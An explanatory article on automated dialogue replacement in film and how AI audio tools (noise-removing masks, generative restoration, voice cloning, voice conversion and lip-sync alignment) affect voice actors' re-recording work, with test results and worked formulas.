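# Automated dialogue replacement (ADR) and the work of voice actors under AI audio tools

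## How film dialogue is recorded, repaired and replaced

Automated dialogue replacement, or ADR, is the re-recording of film and television dialogue in a studio after the shoot, in time with the finished picture. People in the trade also call it looping, or post-synchronisation in Britain. Despite the word "automated", a person performs the line again, usually the actor who played the part, standing at a microphone and watching the scene. Directors generally prefer production sound, the dialogue recorded on set. They turn to ADR when that recording fails, or when the film needs words that nobody spoke during the shoot.

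Some AI audio tools clean damaged recordings well enough that the actor does not have to come back to re-record lines, while others generate, alter or translate speech without an actor present. How much ADR work these tools can displace depends on why a production wanted the ADR session.

### From the set to the cutting room

When an actor speaks a line while walking down a busy street, two microphones usually pick it up: a directional one on a pole just out of frame (the boom) and a small one on the actor's body (the lavalier, or lav). The production sound mixer, who runs sound on set, records each microphone on its own track and also makes a quick combined mix, which the picture editor normally uses when cutting the film.

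The line then goes to the dialogue editor. Brad Semenoff, whose credits include *Jurassic World* and *Loki*, described the job in an interview with Doug Siebum. He picks the best of the separate microphone tracks for each shot. To keep the background sound consistent when the picture cuts between camera angles, he adds "fill", which is taken from the gaps between lines in the same scene. He removes clicks and bumps. If a noise falls on a word, he looks for a usable version in another take and replaces as little as he can. He usually applies 6 to 8 decibels of noise reduction, and never more than about 10, because too much degrades the voice. His motto is "do no harm to the dialogue", and he keeps the untreated clip muted on a nearby track in case the mixer wants it back.

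Some lines can't be repaired with these methods. The *ADR* chapter of the handbook *Dialogue Editing for Motion Pictures* gives the example of an actress who steps on a creaky floorboard at the same word in every take, which leaves the editor no clean version to borrow. Semenoff also asks for ADR of borderline lines, in case the production version isn't good enough on the mixing stage. The production version stays in the session on its own tracks and the mixer can go back to it, so the audience may never hear the re-recorded line.

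### The ADR session

The lines an actor re-records come from two lists. The ADR supervisor, or the dialogue editor on shows where one person does both jobs, lists the lines with technical problems. The director and producers list the lines they want re-recorded for other reasons, such as to get a better reading or add a piece of plot. The picture department often sends a first version of this second list, which Rebeca Lindenfeld, a New York sound editor, calls an "ADR Tracker" in CineMontage's *What Our Members Do* (2024). The supervisor turns both lists into a cue sheet that gives each line's character, words, and exact start and stop points in the film.

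The production then has to schedule the actor. On an average project the actor comes in once, shortly before the final mix, according to the ADR mixer Jeffrey Roy in Rochinich's interview *Jeffrey Roy on ADR mixing and Andrei Tarkovsky's "Stalker"* (2017). Large films may need several visits. Greg Crawford, an Atlanta ADR engineer, calls scheduling the hardest part of his job in Jeff Hinton's *Everything You Need to Know About ADR in Film* (2018), since the actor may be in one city and the director in another, listening over a remote link. An actor on a television series may just walk over from the set next door and stay for ten minutes.

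The ADR mixer runs the recording itself. Before the actor arrives, the mixer finds out which microphones the production used and sets up a matching boom and lav in front of a screen. Doc Kane, a mixer at Disney, told the trade magazine Mix in about 2006 that he moves the microphone or the actor whenever the camera angle changes, because a distant shot needs a more distant voice. A cue then goes roughly like this:

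1. The mixer plays the scene, so that the actor can recover the mood, and then the original line, so that the actor can note its timing, pitch and emphasis.
2. The picture runs again. The actor hears three beeps one second apart and starts speaking where a fourth would fall. Some studios add a visual cue, a line or flash on the picture.
3. The actor repeats the line until there is a take that people like. The sound supervisor watches the sync, the director listens to the performance and the mixer looks after the sound quality.
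4. The mixer plays the chosen take back inside the scene. If everyone is satisfied they go on to the next cue.

When an actor cannot get a line this way, Kane stops showing the picture and plays the original line through the headphones. The actor repeats it immediately, perhaps twenty times, and Kane then pieces together a good version from the takes.

The acting is the hard part of ADR. Walter Murch, the film editor and sound designer, says in the recorded interview *ADR* (2016) that the actor may have shot the scene six or eight months earlier and made three other films since, and that some very good screen actors lack the knack for it. Recreating the physical conditions of the scene helps. Roy watched an actress wrestle with a stool to get the sound of a struggle, and Hinton remembers that the false teeth J.K. Simmons had worn on set arrived in a parcel before a *Spider-Man* session.

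After the session, an ADR editor cuts the chosen take to match the actor's lip movements, shifting words and sometimes adjusting the pitch. The dialogue editor lays background sound from the set underneath so that it doesn't cut out whenever a new line plays. ADR studios have very little echo, so the re-recording mixer, who combines all the sound into the finished soundtrack, adds the echo of a location such as a church or a car park and adjusts the tone to match the lines on either side. The mixer does this first in a premix, balancing the dialogue alone, and then in the final mix with music and effects. Semenoff's last task on a film is to remove all the dialogue, leaving a soundtrack to which other countries can add their own.

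### Why productions replace lines

The reasons fall into seven kinds. They overlap (an added line is often off-screen, for instance), but they make different demands on the performer.

- Noise or technical damage. A generator, a wind machine or a rustling costume covers the words, or a microphone fails. Murch adds science-fiction sets, where plywood floors sound like plywood and the dialogue has to go along with the footsteps. Breaths and grunts belong here too. If no other take will serve, this needs the original actor.
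- A changed or added line. The editor drops a scene, and a line that referred to it stops making sense, or the filmmakers rename a character after the shoot. This also needs the original actor.
- Accent or performance. Test audiences disliked Jodie Foster's French accent in *Elysium*, so the studio had her re-record the whole part in an American one. Meryl Streep, by Hinton's account, will come in for a few minor cues and redo entire scenes because she thinks she can do better. Only the original actor can do this.
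- Softer versions for ratings, television or airlines. The actor records milder words in place of the swearing, normally in the same session as everything else.
- Off-screen speech. Editors like to put new lines where the speaker's face is out of view, on the back of a head or over a shot of something else. There are no lips to match, but the audience knows the voice, so the original actor remains the normal choice.
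- Background voices. Extras keep quiet during the shoot so that the microphones catch the leads cleanly. A loop group, a small team of other actors, supplies the crowd afterwards.
- Another language. Other performers usually speak the translated lines.

Productions routinely use someone other than the original actor only for background voices and foreign versions. They sometimes hire a sound-alike when an actor is unavailable or unwilling, though Hinton says this is uncommon.

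Dubbing replaces a film's dialogue with a translation. *Neural Dubber* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2021), a paper on generating dubbed speech by computer, distinguishes this from ordinary ADR, where the mouth on screen is already forming the words in the script. A perfect match is therefore possible in ADR. In dubbing the mouth is forming different words, so translators look for ones that come close, since an exact match is more or less impossible. A line rewritten in the original language has the same problem. Murch recalls on Web of Stories that Marlon Brando barely moved his lips on set so that he could change his dialogue once he had seen the cut.

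### From loops to beeps

Studios were adding speech to films shot as silents by 1928 at the latest. Sound editor R.J. Kizer dates the general adoption of looping in Hollywood to 1935 in his history of ADR, *Automatic for the People* (2017). An editor cut the picture for one line into a loop of film and the original sound into another loop of exactly the same length. Both played repeatedly until the actor had the rhythm, and then the recordist started recording. Each new line meant threading new loops.

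Loops of 35mm film ran from six to 150 feet, or about four seconds to a minute and forty seconds. An actor who stumbled at the start of a long one had to wait for it to come round. Nobody could play back a whole scene during the session. Kizer quotes a former studio executive on machine rooms with hundreds of loops in cans, in boxes and on the floor. Television producers often had actors record without the picture. In "parrot looping", which Kizer describes in CineMontage's *ADR Addenda* (2017), the actor heard the line and repeated it, much as Kane's struggling actors did decades later.

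The system that replaced loops came into use at Glen Glenn Sound in Los Angeles in 1967 or 1968. An operator entered the start and end of a line with thumbwheels and steel pins. The automation consisted only of a controller that ran the film to the right place, sounded the three beeps, switched the recorder on and off, rewound, and repeated the process until someone stopped it. Glen Glenn first called the system Automated Dialogue Dubbing and then Automatic Dialogue Replacement, according to Kizer, and "automated" stuck after Goldwyn Sound adopted the word in 1973.

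Advertisements for these machines between 1968 and 1973 promised that the new track would go straight to the mix with no editing. Kizer calls the promises "wildly optimistic". Editors no longer had to cut loops, but they still had to fit the takes, and actors still had to perform them.

### How much dialogue gets replaced

Nobody seems to have carefully counted how many lines films replace, and estimates by people in the trade disagree. Jeff Gomillion, an ADR mixer at Universal, told Mix magazine in about 2006 that productions had once re-recorded hundreds of lines, but that a dialogue-heavy feature now needed perhaps 30 or 40. Blair Jackson, the magazine's senior editor, attributed part of the drop to the spread of wireless microphones on set. Digital editing also helped. Into the early 1990s, replacing two or three lines often meant redoing the whole scene so that it would match, but by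 about 2006 a mixer could show the director within seconds that a single new line would fit. Recording and editing tools were therefore reducing the amount of ADR long before AI tools arrived.

BlockReel's *ADR Planning From the Script* (2026), a guide for filmmakers, says that 20 to 30 per cent of the dialogue in a typical feature is re-recorded, and that sound teams mark anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent for re-recording. It offers no data for either range. Gomillion's figure of thirty or forty lines would be only a few per cent of a dialogue-heavy film, so the two sources are very unlikely to be describing the same thing. Gomillion ran the sessions, but the figure is twenty years old and covers only quieter productions.

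The variation in ADR between films is better documented than any average. Gomillion recorded "basically every line" of Francis Coppola's *Dracula* as ADR. Coppola had played mood music during the shoot, and fans roared whenever the monster appeared. Roy describes the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as almost entirely ADR. Recent tools have not ended such heavy use. In *Lydia Tsilipounidaki* (Ghaffar, 2026), Tsilipounidaki, the supervising sound editor of *The Devil Wears Prada 2*, says that noisy costumes and crowds of paparazzi spoiled much of the production sound. Her team "used a lot of tools" on it, but the conversation on the Met Gala steps was still almost a hundred per cent ADR.

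### Cleaning, cloning and converting

AI audio tools differ in the material they start from. Cleaning starts from the line the actor spoke on set and removes noise, echo or other damage, leaving the words and performance unchanged.

Voice cloning builds a model of one person's voice from recordings. Someone still has to supply each new line of dialogue. In text-to-speech, a user types the line and the software speaks it, without a performer.

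In voice conversion, someone speaks the line, and software changes the recording so that it sounds like another voice while keeping the timing and much of the delivery. When the target is a particular actor, the software also needs a model of that actor's voice, so cloning and conversion often go together. Respeecher became known for voice conversion, and Hannan recounts on a Duke University blog that the makers of *The Brutalist* used its technology.

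If a bus drowns out part of an actor's line in a street scene, cleaning the recording may recover it. Cleaning can't supply new words, so if the director later changes the line, the production can call the actor in to record it, generate it from text with a clone of the actor's voice, or have someone else perform it and convert the recording to the actor's voice.

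## How AI tools clean recorded dialogue

Cleaning software starts from a recording in which the actor's voice, the room and the noise have already run together. Engineers write the recording as

y = h * s + n

Here s is the speech as it left the actor's mouth, n is the noise at the microphone and y is the recording. The term h describes how the room changes a sound between the mouth and the microphone. The star stands for convolution: the room turns every instant of the speech into a series of delayed, weaker copies, which add up. *CleanMel* (2025), which introduced a network for cleaning speech, divides h into the direct path, the early reflections and the late reverberation. It also assumes that the speaker stands still so that h stays the same, but h changes as an actor walks through a scene.

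The software receives only the recording, y. Many combinations of voice, room and noise could produce the same recording, so the software needs information about how speech differs from other sounds.

### Spectrograms and masks

AI tools usually start by cutting the recording into overlapping slices, each a few hundredths of a second long, and measuring how much energy each slice has at each frequency. This produces a spectrogram, a grid with time running across and frequency running up. A vowel appears as a stack of thin horizontal bands, and an engine's rumble appears as a smear along the bottom. Even when the noise is as loud as the speech overall, many cells of the grid contain mostly speech or mostly noise.

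A mask is a second grid of the same shape, with a number between 0 and 1 in each cell, and the software multiplies the recording by it. In the simplest version, the ideal binary mask, a cell gets a 1 if the speech in it exceeds the noise by a set margin, and a 0 otherwise. According to *Supervised Speech Separation Based on Deep Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, this was the first target that researchers trained networks to estimate. A gentler version keeps a share of each cell:

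M = S / (S + N)

S is the power of the speech in the cell and N is the power of the noise. If the speech has power 4 and the noise 1, M is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the software keeps most of the cell. If the speech has power 1 and the noise 4, M is 0.2 and the software greatly reduces the cell's volume. The Wiener filter, a much older method of noise reduction, uses the same idea. *A Hierarchical Framework Approach for Voice Activity Detection and Speech Enhancement* describes it as emphasising the frequencies where speech dominates and weakening those where noise dominates.

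A mask can't change the ratio of speech to noise within a cell, because it reduces both by the same factor. The software normally multiplies the sound's amplitude by M, which multiplies its power by M squared. In the first cell, this reduces the speech from 4 to 2.56 and the noise from 1 to 0.64. In the second, it reduces the speech from 1 to 0.04 and the noise from 4 to 0.16. The overall ratio improves because the mask turns the second cell down much further than the first. Together, the cells go from 5 units of speech and 5 of noise to 2.6 of speech and 0.8 of noise.

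The speech is now more than three times as strong as the noise, but it has lost nearly half its power, including almost everything in the second cell, which was cut by 14 decibels. This is one reason why heavy noise reduction makes a voice sound thin, and why the dialogue editor Brad Semenoff stops at about 10 decibels of reduction.

The formula also treats speech and noise as unrelated, although within a single cell the two waves can partly reinforce or cancel each other. Xia, Li and Zhang (2017) corrected for this in *Using Optimal Ratio Mask as Training Target for Supervised Speech Separation* and got generally better results.

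### How a network learns the mask

In a real recording, nobody knows the speech S and the noise N separately, so the software has to estimate the mask M from the mixture. Developers train a neural network to do this on mixtures they make by adding recorded noise to clean speech. Because they have the speech and the noise separately, they can compute the correct mask. The network receives only the mixture, and training adjusts it until its mask is close to the correct one.

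The training sets for these tools are large. Rong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained PASE, a cleaning system from Nanjing University and Cisco, on about 2,000 hours of clean speech. They mixed each clip with noise at a random level, from 5 decibels louder than the speech to 15 decibels quieter, and added room echo to half the clips.

Many newer networks output a clean spectrogram or waveform without using a mask. Researchers call a network "discriminative" or "predictive" if it is trained to produce the single best estimate of the original speech, with or without a mask. These networks are stable and rarely add sounds that weren't in the original speech, but they work poorly when the damage is severe. If the noise of a lorry completely covers a consonant, the recording contains nothing to recover it from, and the output is likely to have a gap or a blur there.

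### Why echo is harder than noise

Noise is a separate sound that the microphone picks up along with the speech. Echo is the speech arriving late, so, as *How much to Dereverberate?* (2025) explains, it is correlated with the signal the software is meant to keep. The echo of one word overlaps the next word in the same voice, and on a spectrogram it looks much more like speech than the noise of a power generator does.

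Some echo is acceptable, so dereverberation, the removal of echo, usually targets only reflections that arrive more than about 50 milliseconds after the direct sound. Those that arrive sooner are called early reflections. Williams (2025), in *Dereverberation Using Binary Residual Masking with Time-Domain Consistency*, trained a network to mark the cells where late reflections lie, so that the software could suppress those cells and leave the direct speech alone. Rong and colleagues trained their network to produce speech that kept the first 50 milliseconds of reflections.

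A film's audience can see the room, so a line spoken in a church would sound wrong with all its echo removed. The mixer would have to put some echo back, as with a line recorded in an ADR studio.

### Making the speech anew

Generative restoration takes a different route. The network learns what clean speech sounds like in general, and then produces a new piece of clean speech that fits the damaged recording. AuraSE, a system that Shen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AuraSE*, published in October, works like this:

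1. A speech recogniser, OpenAI's Whisper, writes down the words it detects in the noisy line.
2. The software fills a spectrogram with random noise.
3. The network takes in the random spectrogram, the noisy recording and the transcript, and calculates which way to change the spectrogram to bring it closer to clean speech. The software makes a small change in that direction and repeats the step, ten times in all.
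4. A second network, called a vocoder, turns the finished spectrogram into sound.

In training for step 3, the developers blend the random spectrogram z with the clean one x as (1 − t)z + tx, where t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all speech). They train the network to output x − z, the direction from the noise to the speech. AuraSE's formula differs from this by a very small constant. Researchers call the method flow matching.

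A mask only turns up or down what the microphone picked up on set, while AuraSE's vocoder generates entirely new sound, guided by the recording.

A system like this can therefore make errors that a mask can't. If noise covers the first consonant of "pill", then "bill" and "fill" fit the recording just as well, and the network may produce clear speech with either word. Rong and colleagues call this a linguistic hallucination. They use "acoustic hallucination" for the other main failure, in which the words are right but the voice no longer matches the speaker's.

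PASE builds on WavLM, a model trained on 94,000 hours of speech to fill in missing stretches from their context. When Rong and colleagues trained a network of the same design from scratch, a speech recogniser got 38.6 per cent of the words in its output wrong, against 7.6 per cent with WavLM's earlier training. This suggests that the system recovers words from noise largely by using what it has already learned about the patterns of speech. They also tried leaving out the part of the signal that carries the fine detail of the speaker's voice. The words came out equally well, but similarity to the speaker fell from 0.80 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 means an identical voice.

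Generative systems also give different results on different runs. Shen and colleagues restored 300 clips with eight settings each, and no setting was best for more than 18.3 per cent of the clips. When they chose the best of the eight versions of each clip, the word error rate fell from 8.8 to 5.9 per cent. They treat this as an upper limit, not a practical method, because they had to score each version against the clean original. A dialogue editor, though, may be able to choose without the original, since editors have the script and are used to choosing between takes.

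The script might also help the software get the words right. On the same 300 clips, AuraSE's word error rate without a transcript was 12.5 per cent, worse than the 9.9 per cent for the uncleaned noisy recordings. The rate fell to 8.8 per cent with Whisper's transcript and 7.7 per cent with the correct words, which film productions normally have. But software that generates new speech from a written line and a recording of the actor is already some way towards text-to-speech with a cloned voice. This kind of restoration keeps the timing and most of the delivery, as far as the network can detect them, but replaces all of the sound. Whether that still counts as cleaning matters to actors, because a contract may require their consent for voice cloning but not for cleaning.

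### Measuring cleaned speech

Researchers test cleaned speech in several ways whose results often differ. The mean opinion score, or MOS, is the average rating from 1 to 5 that listeners give a clip's quality. Neural networks such as DNSMOS, UTMOS and SCOREQ predict that rating. Word error rate is the number of words a speech recogniser gets wrong, misses or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If the recogniser drops "not" from "I told you not to open that door", it has made one error in eight words, or 12.5 per cent, and reversed the meaning. Speaker similarity compares numerical profiles of two voices.

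In the standard MOS test, listeners hear only the cleaned clip, so they can notice hiss but can't tell whether the tool changed the actor's words. Sach, Fu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* that, for generative systems, ratings like these need a separate check for incorrect speech sounds. Automatic scores can also penalize natural room echo. In one test set that Rong and colleagues used, clean speech scored 4.14 on UTMOS, but only 1.38 when it had natural room echo. An editor who chose tools by that score would favor those that remove the echo.

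Four recent tests measured both quality and accuracy:

- Rong and colleagues mixed 1,000 clips from audiobooks with noise, half of them with echo, and ran them through PASE, four other research systems and one commercial product, Adobe Enhance Speech V2. A recogniser transcribed the results.
- The URGENT challenge is a competition between cleaning systems. Saijo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge*, compared 22 entries on 900 clips in six languages, half of them real recordings. The clips had up to five kinds of damage at once, such as noise, echo, wind and missing data. A recogniser measured errors in characters instead of words.
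- De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, used people in place of a recogniser. Twenty listeners typed out what they heard in noisy clips averaging 11 seconds, in clean versions of them, and in versions cleaned by five research systems.
- Shen and colleagues compared AuraSE with seven other systems on 824 noisy clips with echo and 824 without.

The table gives the errors in each test for the uncleaned recording, the system with the highest quality score, and the system with the fewest errors.

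| Test | Who transcribed | Uncleaned | Highest quality score | Fewest errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | Recogniser | 14.4% | 21.3% (Adobe Enhance Speech V2) | 7.5% (PASE) |
| Saijo and colleagues | Recogniser | 26.6% | 32.1% (a purely generative entry) | 20.2% (a discriminative entry) |
| De Oliveira and colleagues | People | 14.4% | 31.0% (SGMSE+, generative) | 18.8% (NCSN++M, discriminative) |
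| Shen and colleagues, clips with echo | Recogniser | 10.8% | 8.2% (AuraSE) | 8.2% (AuraSE) |

In the first three tests, the best-sounding system, Adobe's, made words harder to recognise than they were in the uncleaned recordings. Its output scored 4.09 on UTMOS, an automated measure of speech quality, compared with 3.26 for the clean originals, but a speech recogniser made 50% more word errors on it than on the uncleaned recordings.

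The test by de Oliveira and colleagues is the most worrying, because human listeners did worse on the output of all five systems than on the noisy originals. However, all five systems were trained on the same dataset, and the sentences in each clip were mostly unrelated, so listeners couldn't use the story to fill in a word as a cinema audience can. The team's review of earlier research also suggests a remedy. The distortions that cleaning introduces seem to do most of the harm, rather than any leftover noise, and speech recognisers do better when some of the original recording is mixed back in. Dialogue editors who use light settings and keep the untreated clip on a nearby track are well placed to do that.

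The figures in the table also overstate the danger for an English-language film. The URGENT results are averages across six languages, including Japanese, which was not in the entrants' training data. Sach and colleagues scored the same purely generative entry on how many individual speech sounds it preserved. In English it scored 0.71, compared with 0.55 for the noisy recordings and 0.81 for the best discriminative entry.

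Rong and colleagues ran a second test on clips with milder noise, which is probably closer to usable production sound. Adobe's tool scored 0.94 for preserving speech sounds, slightly above the 0.90 of the noisy clips. But it scored only 0.75 for similarity to the speaker's voice, while the untouched clips scored 0.94. So with moderate noise, the tool may keep the words clear but still change the voice, which matters more for a famous actor than for a podcast guest.

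Some of the newest systems do better. Shen and colleagues tested nine versions, including two of their own system, AuraSE. With four of them, the cleaned clips had fewer word errors than the uncleaned ones when there was echo, and with three when there wasn't. The best version of AuraSE also led on quality. Because Shen and colleagues had trained it to reduce word errors and preserve voice similarity, they also tested it on real recordings with 15 experienced listeners, who compared each result with the noisy original and marked it down for changed words or a changed voice. AuraSE averaged 3.74 out of 5, and the best rival 3.43. But even AuraSE made voices less similar to the speaker's clean recordings. Without echo, similarity fell from 0.86 before cleaning to 0.79 after.

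Other researchers combine the two approaches. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* that most of the leading entries used a generative network to rebuild what was missing and a discriminative one to preserve what was there. *Read My Lips* (2026) describes a system that uses the speaker's lip movements to help restore noisy speech. Sixteen people compared its results with those of five other systems on 120 video clips, judging which version kept the original words and which sounded more like the original speaker. They preferred it most strongly over two speech enhancement systems and one that works from lip movements. Its word error rate on those clips was 30.7 per cent, far too high for a finished film, though the clips were very noisy.

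Most of this research uses recordings of people reading aloud, whereas film actors whisper, shout and cry. *Absolute Quality Ratings of Speech Enhancement Systems by Listeners of Different Ages* (Torcoli, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Netflix and the hearing-aid company Amplifon, is an exception. The researchers used 20 clips, mostly from films and television programmes, in which the background sound was nearly as loud as the dialogue. They processed each clip in several ways, mostly aiming to lower the background by 20 decibels without removing it, and 107 people rated the sound from 0 to 100.

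The 40 listeners in their twenties rated all four main versions differently, with gaps of 4 to 22 points. Among the 67 listeners aged 60 to 95, the widest gap in any group was about 8 points, and the narrowest gap disappeared. This was true even of those with normal hearing. A mixer may therefore reject a cleaned line for faults that wouldn't lower the ratings of much of the audience. The older listeners, who were Dutch speakers in Belgium, knew less English than the younger ones, but their level of English had no measurable connection with how far apart they rated the versions.

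### The tools film sound departments use

Published tests seldom include the products that film editors use. Rong and colleagues tested a commercial product, but de Oliveira, Shen and Torcoli, with their colleagues, tested systems that came from research groups or were publicly available to download. Evidence about the other products comes mostly from reports by their makers and users.

Smart Post, a company that does sound work for film and television, lists more than a dozen cleaning tools in *Understanding AI in Audio Post* (2025). Its "daily restoration backbone" is iZotope RX, a set of repair programs that includes one for isolating dialogue and another for restoring lost frequencies. It uses CEDAR's VoicEX 2 when the processing must leave no audible trace, and Waves Clarity Vx Pro or Hush for quick passes. It keeps several alternatives, including Accentize dxRevive, for particular kinds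 of noise. It uses Adobe's tool to clean up rough cuts and remote recordings quickly, which fits the test results.

Adobe has also built its tool into Premiere, which many picture editors use to cut films. According to Adobe's documentation, the software first separates a clip into dialogue, music, ambience and sound effects. The editor then sets how much to enhance the dialogue and how much echo to remove. At 0 per cent enhancement the dialogue keeps its original sound, so an editor who hears the voice change can reduce the enhancement. V1 of the enhancement runs on the editor's own computer, while V2, which Rong and colleagues tested, runs on Adobe's servers. *Deep-Learning Framework for Efficient Real-Time Speech Enhancement and Dereverberation* cites Adobe Podcast, a website that offers the same kind of enhancement, as a commercial example of generating clean speech from a damaged recording.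 Premiere's controls don't indicate that the sound may be newly generated.

Smart Post says it can often rescue lines with hiss, hum, clipping (distortion from a signal that was too loud) or a microphone too far from the actor. Heavy wind, waves, strong echo and overlapping sounds limit what it can recover, so it tests a short sample before promising anything. Most of these differences come from how the mask works. A hum stays on a few narrow frequencies for the whole scene, so the software can remove those cells with little damage to the voice. Wind and waves spread across many frequencies and keep changing, and a second voice falls in the same cells as the first. Smart Post also leaves some noise in on purpose, because a slight rustle or a bit of air can keep a line from sounding lifeless.

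### A scene beside a road

Gregg Araki shot a quiet conversation in *I Want Your Sex*, between Cooper Hoffman and Chase Sui Wonders, on a mini-golf course next to a busy road. Traffic drowned out the dialogue in the rough cut, but AI tools cleaned the scene, and the lines are clear in the final mix (McCartney, *Gregg Araki Talks I Want Your Sex*, W Magazine, 2026).

This account comes from Фильм Про's *Как нейросети спасли звук Греггу Араки*, a Russian film site's summary of an interview Araki gave to Deadline in August 2026. The summary doesn't name the software or mention whether the actors re-recorded any lines. Araki says the tools saved dialogue that a low-budget film would otherwise have had to replace or lose. He opposes AI that replaces actors or writers but welcomes it for repairing damaged material in post-production.

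AI tools did not make the recording of the Met Gala conversation in *The Devil Wears Prada 2* usable, probably because the background noise included shouting paparazzi. Shouts are hard for software to separate from dialogue because both are voices. Traffic is easier to remove because it is mostly a low, fairly steady roar, much of it below the frequencies that make words intelligible.

### Which ADR cleaning can remove

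Cleaning addresses only noise and technical damage among the usual reasons for ADR, and how well it works depends on the damage. Generator noise, traffic, hum and the sound of a distant microphone are good candidates. The actress whose floorboard creaked in every take might now keep her original line, if the creak and the word occupy different enough parts of the spectrogram. A rustling costume or someone talking over the line is harder to remove. Cleaning can't recover a line if the microphone failed altogether. It can preserve a breath or grunt only if the actor made the sound on set, and productions often want new ones.

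Better cleaning tools probably also reduce the number of borderline lines that editors add to the ADR list as a precaution, because editors can settle more of those cases before the actor comes in. Editors still have to judge whether a cleaned line sounds like the actor, since generative tools are weakest at preserving the actor's voice.

Cleaning can help with an off-screen line if the actor spoke it during the shoot, but not with changed lines, new accents, better readings, milder words or crowd voices, because the microphones on set never recorded them. It can also help with the soundtrack for a foreign version. When a film's music and effects survive only mixed with its dialogue, Smart Post can sometimes remove the voices, leaving a soundtrack for the dubbing actors to speak over.

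## How AI voices make or change a line

If a director changes a line after the shoot, text-to-speech can generate the new version from typed words in a copy of the actor's voice, with nobody performing it. Voice conversion still needs someone to record the line, but that person doesn't have to be the actor on screen.

### Describing a voice in numbers

Both methods need a description of the voice they are to copy. Developers train a network to tell speakers apart, and the network learns to turn any recording into a list of numbers, often a few hundred, called a speaker embedding. Two recordings of one person give similar lists even when the words differ. Software usually compares two lists, a and b, by the angle between them:

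similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the formula multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. On the bottom, |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers. If each voice had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top would be 12 + 12 = 24, the bottom 5 × 5 = 25, and the similarity 24 / 25 = 0.96. Tests of cleaning tools usually use the same kind of calculation for their similarity scores.

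Some products need only a few seconds of speech to make this description of a voice. Synthesia's *EXPRESS-Voice*, a report on its own cloning model, says that current models often miss the subtleties of a voice and shift it towards generic American or British speech. Synthesia had a reason to stress this fault because it was promoting a rival product. However, an actor's accent is often part of the role, and a change in it would be easy to hear.

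Other products train on a longer recording of the person's voice. ElevenLabs, which sells cloned voices, recommends at least 30 minutes of clean, consistent speech and prefers two to three hours, according to ProVideo Coalition's *Cloned Voice Shootout*. A leading actor may well have spoken for that long on set, but film dialogue is rarely consistent, since the same person murmurs in one scene and yells in the next.

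### From written words to sound

A common design for text-to-speech, which Hu and colleagues adapted for dubbing, handles a line in five steps. Take the single word "no".

1. The software turns the spelling into phonemes, the separate sounds of speech. "No" has two, "n" and "oh".
2. A network predicts how long each phoneme lasts, counted in slices of the spectrogram. At 100 slices a second, it might give "n" 8 slices and "oh" 22, so that the word lasts 0.3 seconds.
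3. The network predicts the pitch and loudness of each slice. A pitch that rises through the "oh" turns the word into a question.
4. Using these predictions and the speaker embedding, the network fills in the spectrogram.
5. A vocoder turns the spectrogram into a sound wave. The spectrogram gives the energy at each frequency but not the exact position of each wave in its cycle, so the vocoder has to supply that. Film sound normally uses 48,000 values a second, which means 480 for every slice.

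With this design, an editor can override the predictions. Giving "oh" 40 slices stretches the word to 0.48 seconds, which helps if the actor on screen holds the vowel.

The harder choice is how to say the line. An actor can say "I told you" as a joke or a threat, and the typed words are the same. Hu and colleagues count this among the main obstacles to using text-to-speech for dubbing, because one text has many correct readings and the software has no information about which one the scene needs.

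Sonantic, a company that worked with the actor Val Kilmer, let users of its AI voices pick an emotion such as fear or anger and set its strength. Other tools take the manner of speaking from the voice sample. When Allan Tépper, who ran the ProVideo Coalition test, asked the editing company Descript how to improve his clone, its support staff told him to record a new sample in the tone he wanted. Each sample makes a separate voice, so an actor who whispers in one scene and rages in another would presumably need at least two.

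### Changing the voice and keeping the performance

Voice conversion gets the reading from a person. Systems differ in detail, but the work usually goes like this:

1. The production collects recordings of the target voice and the developer trains a model on them.
2. A performer records the new line, with the timing and feeling that the scene needs.
3. The software extracts the speech sounds, their timing and their pitch from that recording. It discards as much as it can of the performer's timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different when they sing the same note.
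4. The software builds a spectrogram with the same sounds and timing in the target voice, moving the pitch up or down if the two voices sit in different ranges.
5. A vocoder produces the sound wave.

CineMontage's *How AI Is Expanding Choices for Voice and Dialogue Manipulation* describes Respeecher's method, in which the performer's emotion, inflection, pacing and vocal effort, from a whisper to a shout, carry over to the target actor's voice. Alex Serdiuk, Respeecher's chief executive, told the magazine that the company's models compare the timbres of two voices and aren't tied to any vocabulary. The performer can therefore say an invented name or a line in a language that the target actor doesn't speak. The performer's pronunciation also carries over, which helps if the performer speaks the language well and is a problem otherwise.

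With voice conversion, many more people could stand in for the original actor, because they would only have to act, whereas a sound-alike in an ordinary ADR session also has to imitate a famous voice. The production still needs a studio, a director and a performance, and avoids only the original actor's visit.

If the original actor performs the line, conversion can change one feature of the voice, such as the way the actor says a vowel.

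### Fitting a line to the lips

A generated line comes out at its own pace, so even a good performance may run slightly ahead of the mouth on screen. Viewers tolerate late sound better than early sound. According to the broadcasting guidance used to judge results in *Dynamic Temporal Alignment of Speech to Lips* (Halperin, Ephrat and Peleg, 2018), they don't notice a voice that lags the picture by up to 125 milliseconds or leads it by up to 45. At 25 frames a second, that is about three frames late or one frame early.

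Shifting a whole re-recorded line earlier or later rarely syncs it with the original, because a speaker's rhythm varies each time they say a sentence. Alignment software usually uses dynamic time warping, a method from the 1970s that stretches some parts of a recording and squeezes others.

The software cuts the new recording into slices, numbered i, and the picture into frames, numbered j. For every pair it works out a cost d(i,j), which is low when the sound fits the mouth in that frame. It then looks for the cheapest route through the grid of pairs, from the first slice and first frame to the last slice and last frame. The route can't go backwards in time. The total cost of the cheapest route to any cell is

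D(i,j) = d(i,j) + min( D(i−1,j), D(i,j−1), D(i−1,j−1) )

The three terms are the cells from which a route can arrive. A route from D(i−1,j) moves to the next slice of sound but stays on the same frame, which squeezes the sound. A route from D(i,j−1) moves to the next frame but stays on the same slice, which stretches the sound. A route from D(i−1,j−1) moves to the next slice and the next frame.

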